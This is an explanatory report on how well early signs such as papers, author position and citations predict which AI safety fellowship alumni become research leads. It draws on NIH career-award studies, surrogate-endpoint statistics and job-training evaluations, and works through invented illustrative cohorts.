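# Early signs of research leadership among AI safety fellows, and how well they predict it

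## Why research leaders appear years after a fellowship ends

An AI safety fellowship is a short, funded period of research under an experienced mentor, for people who want to work on reducing the risks from advanced artificial intelligence. Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* maps the projects on offer in December 2026 from four programs: MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) describes a policy version, in which fellows spent January to April on an AI governance project with a supervisor.

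MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) is one such program and has run since late 2021. Fellows spend about 12 weeks in Berkeley, in London or working remotely, with mentors from AI companies, government institutes and nonprofits. Most take on their own research project, which they scope with their mentor in the early weeks. They write a research plan and later present a poster, and a staff research manager helps when the work stalls. Afterwards they can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. About three quarters of fellows continue into the extension, and MATS selects them based on the mentor's endorsement and a blind review of the plan and poster. MATS expects fellows in the extension to work with high autonomy. Even so, a fellow who stays for the longest extension leaves with little more than a year of research, all of it done with a mentor available.

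Funders of these programs hope some fellows will go on to become research leads, people who choose research questions and direct others' work on them. Universities usually call such a person a principal investigator, or PI. The job requires more than research skill. *Funding Landscape of Early-Career Scientists* (Raptis, Gasque and colleagues, 2026) reports that new PhDs in space physics have the skills to answer scientific questions but not the means to pursue them independently. They spend roughly the next decade developing ideas, building collaborations, mentoring students and finding steady funding.

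Research leads in AI safety may not hold a university post. Some run a team inside a company, and others start an organisation, as MATS alumni did with the safety lab Apollo Research. In August 2026 MATS announced a separate Residency of 6 to 24 months for experienced researchers, with one track for people founding a new research agenda or an organisation to pursue it. According to the announcement, work on foundational problems often takes years of concentrated effort. MATS presumably does not expect its fellowship alone to prepare people to lead, since it has added a second, longer stage for would-be leaders.

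### The renewal comes first

Fellowship funding runs on a much shorter cycle. Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder now called Coefficient Giving, supported MATS in five rounds over about two years, at intervals of five to seven months. The first three rounds were in April 2022, November 2022 (for the third cohort), and June 2023. Grants worth $2,641,368 followed in November 2023, and six months later the funder made the two grants in *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0*, together worth $2,381,609. It also supports other fellowship programs, including ERA, which received $2,344,072 for its 2025 AI fellowships.

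The programs have sped up. In 2026 MATS moved to three fellowships a year, and its first autumn cohort ran from 28 September to 4 December. Applications for the next cohort, which starts on 19 January 2027, closed on 6 September, before the autumn cohort had begun. A funder deciding on the next year's money can know what the current fellows proposed, what their mentors thought of them and perhaps whether a paper is on the way, but not who will be running a research team in 2031.

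Funders can't wait for that answer, because a program without money closes or loses its staff long before the answer arrives. So they use proxies, which are things they can measure now that stand in for an outcome nobody can see yet, such as a first paper, a grant, or a mentor's rating. Funders need proxies because of this delay, whether or not any particular proxy is reliable.

### Fixing the outcome

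Before choosing a proxy, a funder has to write down which later outcome the proxy is supposed to predict. Studies of scientists have mostly used outcomes that leave a public record. Many count a researcher as a research lead after a first major grant. Schmidt, Boulanger-Espeut and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of the National Cancer Institute (NCI) Pathway to Independence Award (K99/R00)*, used a first application for such a grant, on the reasoning that universities typically bar postdocs from applying as principal investigators (PIs). Van Dijk, Manor and Carey, in *Publication metrics and success on the academic job market* (2014), counted a researcher as a PI after three last-author papers, since in biomedicine the head of the laboratory usually signs last. The science blog NeuroDojo (2014) called this definition peculiar, though it found much of interest in the paper. For AI safety,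 the natural candidates are founding an organisation or running a research team, but loose wording can mislead. In January 2026 MATS reported that around 10% of its alumni had co-founded "AI safety organizations or research teams"; by August it gave the same figure for alumni who had co-founded "active AI safety startups". Those are different achievements, and neither is quite research leadership, since a co-founder may handle operations and a person can lead a team at a large company without founding anything. A funder who leaves the definition open until the results are in can nearly always find a version under which the program did well, or badly. A definition such as "within five years of starting the fellowship, directs the research of at least two other people" is crude, but two people checking the same fellow would reach the same verdict.

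### How long the wait is

Biomedical research has the best figures on the delay, because the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) keeps public records of who won which grant and when. Its K99 award is meant to help postdocs become heads of laboratories. It pays for up to two years of mentored research and then, if the holder gets a faculty job, up to three years of independent work. The next milestone is usually an R01, the standard large NIH grant for an investigator's own project.

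*NIH Career Development Awards*, by Conte and Omary, reports that 30.3% of people who received a K99 between 2008 and 2012 had an R01 within five years. The seven-year figure was 48.4%, but it covers only the awards of 2008 to 2010, because the data ended in 2017, before later recipients had reached seven years. The two percentages therefore describe different groups. If those groups were broadly alike, more than a third of the people who had an R01 by year seven would still have looked like failures at year five. *Trends in NIH-supported career development funding*, by Conte, Schnell and colleagues (2020), shows a similar increase for three other NIH career awards, with rates of 19% to 23% at five years and 30% to 37% at seven.

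NIH had also already selected these people. Only about a quarter of K99 applicants won an award in the period Conte and Omary studied, and winners had typically finished a doctorate some years earlier. The wait is therefore longer when measured from the doctorate. In the cancer institute's data, Schmidt and colleagues found a median of eight years between the PhD and a K99 holder's first application for a research project grant, and any award would come after that.

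In *National Institutes of Health funding to neurosurgery departments, FY2015–FY2025*, Lawson McLean, Kahr and Senft (2026) traced 266 researchers who entered the records of those departments by 2019 with a training fellowship or a mentored career award. About one in five (55) later held an independent research award. The median wait among those 55 was five years, and the middle half waited between four and nine. Lawson McLean and colleagues describe this timing as broadly consistent with other surgical specialties.

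That median covers only the people who made the move, not the other 211, some of whom may yet succeed. The most recent entrants had about six years of follow-up, too short to observe a nine-year wait, so the true median could be longer. Others may have succeeded without being counted, because the study followed grants held in neurosurgery departments and would miss a researcher who won one in a neurology department or from a private foundation. The one-in-five figure barely changed when the researchers moved the entry cut-off from 2017 to 2020, which is somewhat reassuring.

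Career stage at the start mattered far more. Of 104 people with mentored career awards, 42 later received independent funding, compared with 13 of 162 people with training fellowships, which mostly support people at an earlier stage. A 12-week AI safety fellowship is probably closer to a training fellowship, at least for fellows who arrive without a research record.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to AI safety. Much of the academic delay comes from waiting for a faculty job to open and a grant panel to approve funding. Schmidt and colleagues cite an estimate of four to five years for a newly hired researcher to become established. A MATS fellow who wants to start an organisation needs money and colleagues but no tenure-track post, and alumni had founded more than 30 initiatives by January 2026, a little over four years after the program began. Some leaders clearly emerge faster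 than in biomedicine, but MATS doesn't report how long after the fellowship alumni founded these initiatives. Its first fellows are only now about five years out, the point at which fewer than a third of K99 holders had their R01. Nearly all other fellows have yet to reach the stage when a biomedical researcher would have become a PI.

### Comparing cohorts of different ages

A record is censored if it ends before the outcome has had time to occur. Censoring causes problems when an evaluator treats "not yet" as "no", and it is worst when some groups have had much more time than others.

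MATS, for example, tracks the papers that fellows publish after the program. The table shows the counts for each cohort from MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, with percentages calculated from them.

| Latest cohort | Fellows | With at least one tracked paper | Share | Mean citations per fellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 26 | 14 | 54% | 41.7 |
| 5.1 | 25 | 19 | 76% | 45.9 |
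| 6.0 | 42 | 26 | 62% | 33.0 |
| 6.1 | 33 | 31 | 94% | 37.8 |
| 7.0 | 27 | 19 | 70% | 10.3 |
| 7.1 | 46 | 37 | 80% | 18.9 |
| 8.0 | 21 | 10 | 48% | 0.9 |
| 8.1 | 75 | 47 | 63% | 8.3 |
| 9.0 | 87 | 12 | 14% | 2.2 |

In cohort 6.0, 26 of 42 fellows (62%) had a tracked paper, compared with 12 of 87 (14%) in cohort 9.0. MATS warns against comparing these raw rates because the 6.0 fellows had had about two years to publish and the 9.0 fellows about six months. A paper takes months to write and often months more to get through review, and most of the 75 fellows in cohort 9.0 without a paper had not had the time. The counts therefore don't show whether the program was getting better, getting worse or staying the same.

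Having less time since the fellowship reduces citations more than papers, because a paper can only be cited once it is out. Fellows in cohort 8.1 were about as likely to have a paper as those in cohort 6.0 (63% against 62%), but they averaged 8.3 citations against 33.0. The effect would be larger still for outcomes that come later than citations, such as running a team.

The rows may also cover different groups of fellows. MATS files each fellow under the latest cohort they took part in, and the numbering suggests that a row such as 6.1 holds those who stayed for the extension. If so, the 6.0 row contains mainly fellows who left after the first phase, while the 9.0 row contains everyone from that intake. Combining 6.0 and 6.1 gives a better comparison for cohort 9.0, with 57 of 75 fellows (76%) having a paper. This makes the apparent drop steeper, but doesn't show whether it is real.

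The remedy is to compare cohorts the same length of time after they start. To compare cohort 6.0 with cohort 9.0, an evaluator would measure how long the 9.0 fellows have had since starting, then count only the papers that each fellow in either cohort published within that long of their own start date. This requires a date for every paper, so totals to date, like those in the table, are not enough.

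Time to research leadership should be counted from the first day of the main program for every fellow. If the count starts when a fellow leaves, someone who stayed for a 12-month extension has had a year more of funded research by then than someone who left after 12 weeks.

Conte and Omary followed the same-age rule by including only K99 holders with a full five years of follow-up in their five-year figure, and only those with a full seven in their seven-year figure. The rule was harder for Schmidt and colleagues to apply, because they compared K99 holders with holders of an earlier-stage fellowship, who typically apply two to three years sooner. They drew the fellowship group from 2005 to 2015 and the K99 group from 2007 to 2017 so that both would have had a similar time to become independent.

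Under this rule, the youngest cohort sets the window for all of them. Six months after cohort 9.0, an evaluator can compare early papers but can learn almost nothing about leadership. Lengthening the window means dropping recent cohorts, as Conte and Omary had to do when they went from five award years to three. A fair seven-year comparison can include only cohorts that are at least seven years old, and the program may have changed its mentors, selection and size since then.

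Researchers compared at the same age may still have faced different conditions. Raptis and colleagues report that a NASA grant for early-career investigators in heliophysics, the study of the Sun and its effects on space and the planets, went to 13 of 47 proposals in 2022 and 5 of 88 in 2024. Of two researchers of the same age and ability, one could win a major grant and the other miss out because they applied two years apart. The availability of AI safety jobs and grants could vary in the same way, so a difference between cohorts at the same age still needs checking against what was available to each.

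### Leaders who are errors in the data

An evaluator following hundreds of alumni over many years may want to use a publication database. The usual method assumes that researchers become principal investigators (PIs) when they publish their first last-author paper, and counts the years between that paper and their first paper of any kind. *Evaluating authorship disambiguation quality through anomaly analysis on researchers' career transition* (Zhou and Sun, 2024) applies this method to 5.8 million biomedical authors in OpenAlex, a large open database of scholarly work. All of them first published after 1999 and had at least one last-author paper.

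About 62% appeared to have published their first last-author paper in the same year as their first paper of any kind. That would make the median wait to become a PI in biomedicine zero years, which is implausible. The more likely explanation is that the database matches names to people badly. If it splits one senior scientist into two profiles, the second can begin with a last-author paper, making it look as if the scientist became a PI immediately.

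Zhou and Sun tested that explanation by comparing authors who should be easier to identify with those who should be harder, among people who reached last authorship within five years. Among authors with no affiliation in the database, more than 80% had a last-author paper in their debut year, against about 60% of those with one. The share was about 40% among authors with an ORCID, a personal identifier that researchers register for themselves, and at least 70% among those without. The pattern fits matching errors well, but it does not show that every such case is an error, and people who register an ORCID may differ from the rest in other ways. Still, 40% is far too high to be a believable share of researchers who head a laboratory in their debut year, so an identifier reduces matching errors but does not eliminate them.

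This error is dangerous when evaluating a fellowship because it hides the delay between the program and research leadership. A database search could turn up several alumni who appear to be research leads within a year of the program, and a funder eager for early results would have little reason to doubt them. MATS had 631 alumni in August 2026, few enough to check by hand. An evaluator can ask each fellow for a publication list in an alumni survey, and treat any last-author paper from a fellow's first year of publishing as a probable mismatch until someone has checked it.

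## How to test whether a proxy predicts leadership

An evaluator who knows which members of an old cohort became research leads can check the early records to see whether a proxy would have picked them out. Suppose 200 people complete a fellowship, and ten years later 20 of them are research leads. The base rate, the share of all fellows who become leads, is 10%. Suppose also that the proxy "flags" every fellow who has a paper within 18 months of starting.

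| Invented cohort | Became a lead | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (has a paper) | 14 | 36 | 50 |
| Not flagged | 6 | 144 | 150 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The proxy flagged 14 of the 20 eventual leads, so its sensitivity is 70%. It also flagged 36 of the 180 fellows who never led, which is a false positive rate of 20%.

A funder looking at a current fellow can see whether the fellow has a paper and wants to know the chance that the fellow will become a lead. Of the 50 fellows with a paper, 14 (28%) became leads. That is nearly three times the base rate of 10%, but most fellows with a paper still did not become leads. Of the 150 without a paper, 144 (96%) did not become leads, only slightly more than the 90% for the whole cohort. Overall accuracy is misleading because so few fellows become leads. A funder who predicted leadership for only the fellows with a paper would be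 correct for 158 of the 200, fewer than the 180 for a funder who predicted that nobody would lead.

The 28% also depends on the base rate. If only 20 fellows in 1,000 became leads, the same proxy would flag 14 of them along with 196 others, and only 7% of the flagged fellows would become leads. So a finding that "28% of fellows with a paper became leads" in a highly selective program can't be assumed to hold in a less selective one, even if the sensitivity and false positive rate are the same in both.

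AUC combines the two rates into one number that doesn't depend on the base rate. If we pick one eventual lead and one other fellow at random, the chance that only the lead has a paper is 0.70 × 0.80, or 56%. The chance that both or neither have one is 38%, and by convention half of these ties count as correct. The AUC is therefore 0.56 + 0.19 = 0.75, halfway between guessing (0.5) and perfect prediction (1).

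### Estimating the number of leads before they appear

With the sensitivity and false positive rate from an old cohort, an evaluator can estimate how many leads a new cohort will produce from the share of its fellows whom the proxy flags. The method comes from epidemiology, where Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it in a few lines. The flagged fellows are a mixture of future leads and false positives, so if *p* is the unknown base rate,

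flagged share = sensitivity × *p* + false positive rate × (1 − *p*).

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate).

In the invented cohort, the proxy flags 50 of 200 fellows, or 25%, so the formula gives (0.25 − 0.20) / 0.50 = 10%, which matches the actual base rate. The formula fails if the sensitivity equals the false positive rate, because a proxy that flags leads and non-leads equally often can't show how many leads there are. It can also give impossible estimates, such as a base rate of −4% if only 18% of a new cohort had a paper. That would happen either by chance or because the old sensitivity and false positive rate don't apply to the new fellows.

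Noise is a larger problem. In a cohort of 100 with the same base rate, about 25 fellows would have a paper, and chance alone will often move that count by four or five. Each additional fellow with a paper raises the estimated share of leads by two percentage points, because the formula divides by 0.50. Edwards and colleagues' variance formula gives a 95% margin of about plus or minus 17 points, so an estimate of 10% is compatible with anything from no leads to 27%. A program that produced leads at twice the rate would have about 30 fellows with a paper instead of 25, so we can hardly distinguish a good program from a poor one using a single cohort's count.

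That margin is also correct only if the 70% and the 20% are known exactly. If the evaluator had estimated both from the invented cohort of 200, the margin would be about 20 points. Waiting ten years and counting the actual leads in a cohort of 100 would give a margin of about 6 points. Pooling cohorts narrows the margin slowly. Even with all 631 MATS alumni, it would be about 7 points, provided the two rates were known and the same in every cohort.

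Edwards and colleagues give a real example in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. Correcting for the test's errors lowered the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty came from the test's false positive rate, which was estimated in a validation study with only 32 uninfected people. They think the largest barrier to using the formula may be the lack of suitable figures for the error rates, which must apply to the group under study as well as the group they were measured in. AI safety fellowships have even less to work with than the HIV researchers did, because hardly any of their cohorts are old enough to supply these rates.

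### When the data leave people out

Sensitivity is the easier rate to find, because successful people are easy to list. In *Early-career factors largely determine the future impact of prominent researchers*, Krauss, Danús and Sales-Pardo (2023) took the 100 researchers with the highest h-index in each of eight fields, from genetics to philosophy of science. (A researcher with an h-index of 64 has 64 papers with at least 64 citations each.) They checked each person's first five years of publishing for four features: a post at one of the world's top 25 universities, a paper in one of the field's top five journals, most papers in top-quartile journals, and a paper written with another of the prominent researchers. Across all eight fields together, 92% had at least one feature, and the share reached 95% in four of the fields. The abstract reports over 95% "across multiple fields".

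This is a high sensitivity, but a proxy that flagged every scientist would have a sensitivity of 100%. A funder would also need to know how many scientists had one of these features and never became prominent, and Krauss and colleagues did not follow any such people. In the invented cohort, a proxy with 92% sensitivity would flag about 18 of the 20 leads. Half of the flagged fellows would become leads if 10% of the other fellows also had one of the features, but only one in six would if 50% of the others had one.

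For comparison, Krauss and colleagues estimate that 0.6% of researchers worldwide are at a top-25 university, and that about 14% of junior researchers have written a paper with a senior one. But these are rough world averages for one feature at a time, so they don't show what share of ordinary young researchers have at least one of the four features. Their figure for top journals counts papers in the top 5% of their field rather than papers in five particular journals, so it isn't directly comparable.

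*Early coauthorship with top scientists predicts success in academic careers* has a more useful design because it covers scientists who did not reach the top as well as those who did. Times Higher Education reports the main result, from a pool of more than 22,000 people. Of those who wrote a paper with a leading scientist in their first three years, 32.5% were highly cited by year 20, compared with 19.1% of those who did not. The corresponding figures in the invented cohort are 28% and 4%, so early coauthorship is a much weaker proxy than the one in that cohort.

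Even so, the pool left out many people because it included only those with careers of at least 20 years, at least ten papers, and a publication at least every five years, according to Chemistry World. Almost one in four of those included were among the top 5% of cited authors in their discipline, presumably because most people who would have ranked lower had already left. An early paper with a famous co-author may also affect who stays in science, but this pool cannot show that effect. Tracking only the fellowship alumni who still work in AI safety would similarly hide any effect on who stays in the field.

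A different problem arises when a program has already used the proxy to choose its fellows. Suppose ten people apply to a fellowship and take a test, and that someone could rate the later research of all ten, whether or not they got in.

| Test score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later research rating | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 9 | 7 | 10 | 8 |

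Across all ten applicants, the correlation between test and rating is 0.87, so the test is excellent. If the program admits the four highest scorers, it will see only their ratings of 9, 7, 10 and 8, which have exactly zero correlation with their test scores. The test picked the four best researchers, but an evaluator would conclude that it is useless. This effect, called range restriction, is still large for real tests, which are much less accurate. For a test with a correlation of 0.5 among all applicants and scores that follow a bell curve, admitting the top tenth would reduce the correlation among fellows to about 0.23.

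Range restriction might help explain why one fellowship's coding test predicted admission but not performance. Programs also seldom select on only one measure. Someone admitted despite a low test score probably had something else in their favour, such as a strong reference, and this can push the correlation between test scores and performance among fellows down further, or even below zero.

The same thing may be happening among the prominent researchers. Krauss and colleagues used the four early features, plus gender and location, to predict where people would rank within this elite after 20 years. They correctly placed 38% of the top quarter and 40% of the bottom quarter, against 25% by chance. Researchers dispute how well anyone can predict an h-index, and this result is weak, but everyone in the sample was already near the top of their field. The features might separate prominent scientists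 from ordinary ones much better than they separate prominent scientists from each other.

A program deciding whether to keep a test in its application process needs the correlation between test scores and later leadership among all applicants, which it can only measure by following some of the people it turned down. But a funder using test scores to guess which current fellows will lead needs the correlation among fellows, even if it is low.

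### Predicting a person is not the same as judging a program

A proxy that passes all of these tests and picks out future leads could still be useless for deciding whether the fellowship did any good. All 14 of the flagged leads in the invented cohort might have become leads without the program, because it admitted people who were going to succeed anyway. Even if fellows with papers are more likely to lead, it takes different evidence to show that a program will produce more leads by producing more papers, because that is a claim about cause and effect.

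The best evidence that a proxy can diverge from a program's actual effect comes from job training. *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2011) studied a large US program under the Job Training Partnership Act. The government judged training centres by participants' employment and wages when they left, and by their employment and weekly earnings 13 weeks later. At 16 centres, researchers had also randomly assigned accepted applicants either to the program or to a control group that could not use it for 18 months. This let Heckman and colleagues compare the short-run measures with the program's actual effect over 18 and 30 months.

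The study could not observe the program's effect on any one person, since nobody can both take part and stay out. Instead it compared participants with controls to estimate the effect in 43 overlapping subgroups, defined by traits such as age, schooling and training centre. It then checked whether the subgroups with better results on leaving the program also gained most from it. Mostly they did not, and the quick measures never accounted for more than about 12% of the variation in effects. Many of the relationships were negative. Among women, each extra dollar of hourly wage on leaving was associated with a $578 smaller program effect on 18-month earnings, though this estimate is imprecise (standard error $304). Employment among men was the main exception, with some positive relationships.

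A likely reason is that people who left with good wages would often have found good jobs without help. In a 2002 paper on the same program, Heckman, Heinrich and Smith note that such measures include no estimate of what would have happened otherwise, even in the short run. The 16 centres had volunteered, and a research fellowship is very different from job training for people on low incomes. But of six similar studies that Heckman and colleagues reviewed, four reached much the same conclusion and two were mixed. The most favourable study was of a program that gave everyone similar training for one occupation.

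Medical researchers face this problem when they judge a drug by an early measure, such as tumour size, instead of survival. *Informed decision‐making* (Weir and Taylor, 2022) describes how statisticians came to measure the link between the early measure and the final outcome at two levels. At the patient level, they ask whether people with better results on the early measure go on to do better. At the trial level, they ask whether treatments with a larger effect on the early measure also have a larger effect on the final outcome. Guidance for the UK's health technology agency warns that patient-level association alone is not enough. For fellowships, the equivalent of trial-level evidence would be a set of programs, each with a comparison group and a final count of research leads, but the field is too young to have one.

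### What would make a proxy a surrogate

A surrogate is a proxy good enough that a program's effect on it shows the program's effect on the final outcome. The biostatistician Ross Prentice gave the standard definition in 1989. As Weir and Taylor explain, a test of whether the treatment changes the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it changes the final outcome. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events in trials* lists the four criteria usually drawn from his work. They are as follows, with a fellowship as the treatment, papers as the proxy and research leadership as the outcome.

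1. The fellowship changes how many people become research leads.
2. The fellowship changes how many people have papers.
3. People with papers are more or less likely to become leads than people without.
4. Among people with the same record of papers, those who did the fellowship are no more or less likely to become leads than those who did not.

The fourth criterion is the most demanding, because it requires everything the fellowship does for future leadership to show up in papers. If fellows also meet future co-founders or learn how to choose a research question, a fellow and a non-fellow with identical publication lists will have different prospects, and an evaluator who looks only at papers will miss part of the benefit. Checking the first criterion requires the long-run result that the surrogate was meant to replace. A reporting guideline for clinical trials, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints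 in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, describes Prentice's criteria as conceptually important but of limited use in practice. A marker that meets the criteria for one treatment can also fail them for another.

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) describes a more practical approach that combines several proxies into one. It needs two datasets. The first, usually older, contains people's early proxies, background traits and final outcomes. The evaluator uses it to build a formula that predicts the outcome from the proxies and traits, and this prediction is called the surrogate index. The second dataset contains people who did the program and a comparison group who did not, with early proxies for both but no final outcomes yet. The evaluator calculates the index for everyone in the second dataset, and the difference between the two groups' averages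 is the program's estimated long-run effect.

The estimate is correct under three assumptions. Unconfoundedness means that, after adjusting for known background traits, the program and comparison groups do not differ in ways that affect the results. Random assignment guarantees this. Surrogacy is Prentice's fourth criterion, applied to all the proxies together. Using several proxies makes it more believable, because a benefit that doesn't appear in one may appear in another. Comparability means that people with the same proxies and background have the same chance of the final outcome in both sets of data.

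Athey and colleagues tested the method on a California job program for welfare recipients, using nine years of results from a randomized trial. In Riverside County, the program raised average employment over the nine years by 6.4 percentage points. Measuring the effect over the first six quarters and assuming it would last would have given an estimate of 11.7 points, which is too high because the early gain faded. The surrogate index, built from the same six quarters and long-run records from three other places, gave 6.1. With only one quarter of data it gave 1.1, so even a good index can be badly wrong when used too early.

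This success doesn't contradict Heckman and colleagues, because the index compares participants with a control group and the government's performance measures did not. Predicting employment was also easier than predicting research leadership. Athey and colleagues predicted average employment over 36 quarters from data that included the first six, so the proxy was partly the outcome. Fellows don't lead research teams in their first 18 months, so an early proxy for leadership wouldn't have that overlap. The result also depended heavily on the surrogacy assumption. Without it, the data from six quarters could only place the effect between a fall of 18.6 points and a rise of 12.4.

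### How a proxy can rise without the outcome

The invented cohort shows how much the predicted number of leads can depend on why a proxy has risen. Suppose the program hires a writing coach, and the share of fellows with a paper rises from 25% to 35%. The surrogate index gives fellows a 28% chance of leading if they have a paper and 4% if they don't. Ten fellows in every hundred have moved from 4% to 28%, so the index predicts 2.4 more leads per hundred. The correction formula from epidemiology estimates that (0.35 − 0.20) / 0.50 = 30% of fellows will lead, which is 20 more per hundred than before the coach was hired.

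The answers differ so widely because they rest on different assumptions. The correction formula is right if the program has more future leads than before, while leads and non-leads write papers at the same rates as before. The surrogate index is right if writing a paper raises a coached fellow's chance of leading as much as it did for earlier fellows who wrote one without a coach. Neither is right if the coach has only helped people who were never going to lead, because then the false positive rate has gone up and the number of leads hasn't changed.

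A hidden trait can produce that last result even when papers do matter. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that a proxy may mislead even if it carries all of a treatment's effect, when something unobserved influences both the proxy and the outcome. Able researchers write more papers and are also more likely to lead, so part of the link between papers and leadership reflects ability. Coaching helps fellows produce papers without making them abler, so an estimate of its effect on leadership based on that link will be too high.

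A proxy and the outcome it is meant to predict can move in opposite directions, as they did at Facebook. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of its usual quality controls, including those against clickbait. After one month these users were more active by most measures, viewing about 0.4% more posts and other items. After two years they were less active than everyone else. An evaluator who used one month's activity as a proxy would have approved a change that reduced activity in the long run. Athey and colleagues describe a related danger in schools, where "teaching to the test" can raise scores without the lasting benefit that higher scores used to indicate.

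Such reversals may be uncommon. Sigerson and colleagues base their paper on a workshop of 26 experts from online platforms and universities, most of whom thought that short-run and long-run effects usually go in the same direction. Microsoft had found no experiment in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. But the experts were mostly comparing early and late versions of the same measure, such as visits after a week and visits after six months. They expected early versions to predict less well when the outcome is a rare, one-time event, and becoming a research lead is closer to that kind of outcome.

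Even under good conditions, using a surrogate index leads to a fair number of wrong decisions. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) used data from 200 randomized comparisons of two versions of Netflix's service. Of the changes that looked good on the index after two weeks, 79% also looked good after two months. But the index identified only 65% of the changes that looked good after two months. A fellowship has far less data, with only a handful of cohorts, and has to wait years rather than weeks for outcomes.

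### What a fellowship could check

The claim that a proxy predicts which fellows will lead is the easiest to test, and testing it mainly takes good records. The program has to record each fellow's proxies at a fixed time after the start, before anyone knows the outcomes, and then follow everyone, including people who leave the field. Once the oldest cohorts have had time to produce leads, the program can fill in the same table as for the invented cohort. The main limit on precision is the number of leads. With 20 leads, a measured sensitivity of 70% has a margin of error of about 20 points.

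The assumptions about cause and effect are harder to check, and each needs a comparison group. A program can secure unconfoundedness by holding a lottery among applicants it finds equally promising. Without a lottery, it can check that fellows and rejected applicants had similar records beforehand, but not that they were equally able or determined. With a lottery, a program could learn within a year or two whether the fellowship raises the proxy, which is Prentice's second criterion, but learning whether it produces more research leads would take much longer. If 10% of 100 lottery winners and 5% of 100 losers eventually became leads, the 5-point difference would have a margin of error of about 7 points.

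Nobody can test surrogacy for research leadership until the final outcomes are in for both groups, but the program can run a partial check sooner by using an intermediate milestone in place of leadership. For example, it could use papers at 18 months as the proxy and supervising another researcher at four years as the outcome. If lottery winners and losers with the same papers differ in how often they supervise, then papers do not capture everything the fellowship does. Athey and colleagues ran this kind of test on the Riverside data. With three or fewer quarters of employment records, the Riverside program still had a clear effect that the proxies missed, and by six quarters no clear effect remained. Passing at four years would not prove that the proxy works at ten, but failing would be a strong reason to add other proxies or stop relying on it.

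Comparability, the assumption that a paper from a 2026 fellow is worth as much as one from a 2022 fellow, is the assumption most likely to fail unnoticed. The program can look for warning signs, such as a sharp rise in papers per fellow, a change in who gets admitted, or a weaker link between papers and the next milestone in recent cohorts. Athey and colleagues found statistical signs that comparability failed in their data, but their final estimate was still close to the truth, so a failed check doesn't always mean a large error. The experts in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop agreed that validating a surrogate takes at least a few experiments that run for the full period. For a fellowship, that means choosing a comparison group now and staying in touch with it into the 2030s.

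## First-author papers, author position and citations

The proxy in the invented cohort was a paper because papers are the easiest early achievement to count. They are public, dated and carry the fellow's name. Most of the real evidence about predicting research leadership also concerns papers, but nearly all of it comes from biomedicine, where a leader is someone who runs a laboratory or holds a large grant. In those studies, how well a paper predicts leadership depends heavily on where the person's name appears in the author list.

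### What a place in the author list means

In biomedicine, the first author usually led the work and the last author usually supervised it. Authors in the middle helped with part of the project. Machine learning papers mostly follow the same order, so a typical fellowship paper lists the fellow first and the mentor last.

Exceptions are common. Two fellows who split the work evenly may mark themselves as equal contributors, and an evaluator who reads only the first name will credit just one of them. Lu, Velten and colleagues (2023) checked for equal contributions by hand in *The changing career paths of PhDs and postdocs trained at EMBL* whenever a former trainee of the European Molecular Biology Laboratory was a paper's second author. Papers in mathematics and theoretical computer science often list authors alphabetically, so the first position doesn't show who contributed most. The last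 position can mislead too. In *Admissions to MD-PhD programs* (Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues, 2025), two of the researchers explain that they have alternated between first and last place on many joint papers.

Author order also doesn't show who thought of the project. A fellow can properly be first author whether they chose the question or carried out a mentor's design. The difference matters for predicting leadership because choosing questions is a large part of a research lead's job.

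### Career award holders

*Association of publication record and independent NIH funding* (Michelson, 2022) followed 6,744 US career development awards that began between 2000 and 2015. These awards pay early-career biomedical researchers to develop their research, usually under a mentor. The study tracked whether recipients went on to win a research project grant, a category that includes the R01 and other NIH grants for an investigator's own work. By the end of 2020, recipients had won a project grant after 3,943 of the awards (58%) and an R01 after 3,150 (47%). Those who succeeded waited a median of 5.0 years for any project grant and 5.6 years for an R01.

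Michelson counted the papers linked to each award and compared how quickly people with different counts won a project grant. The table shows hazard ratios. A ratio of 2 means that, at any given moment, people in that group who don't yet have a grant win one at twice the rate of people with no papers of that kind.

| Papers linked to the award | First author | Last author | Middle author |
|---|---|---|---|
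| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1–4 | 1.22 | 1.99 | 1.04 |
| 5–9 | 1.59 | 2.72 | 1.06 |
| 10–24 | 1.78 | 3.17 | 0.99 |
| 25 or more | 2.40 | 3.12 | 0.94 |

These ratios adjust for papers in the other author positions, the journals, the type of award and the institution. After this adjustment, the number of middle-author papers made no difference to whether recipients won a project grant. Before adjustment, 45% of recipients with no middle-author papers won one, compared with 76% of those with 10 to 24, presumably because people with many middle-author papers also had many first- and last-author papers. A fellowship that reports every paper with a fellow's name on it is therefore mixing a useful count with one that may add nothing.

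Of the 687 recipients with no first- or last-author papers, 158 (23%) later won a project grant, compared with 1,288 of the 1,554 (83%) who had ten or more. Most recipients had one to nine. In Michelson's data, a threshold of ten such papers has a sensitivity of 33% and a false positive rate of 9%. A threshold of one paper identifies 96% of the people who won a grant but also flags 81% of those who didn't. Sorting recipients into these three groups gives an AUC of about 0.66, and using the full counts would probably give a somewhat higher one.

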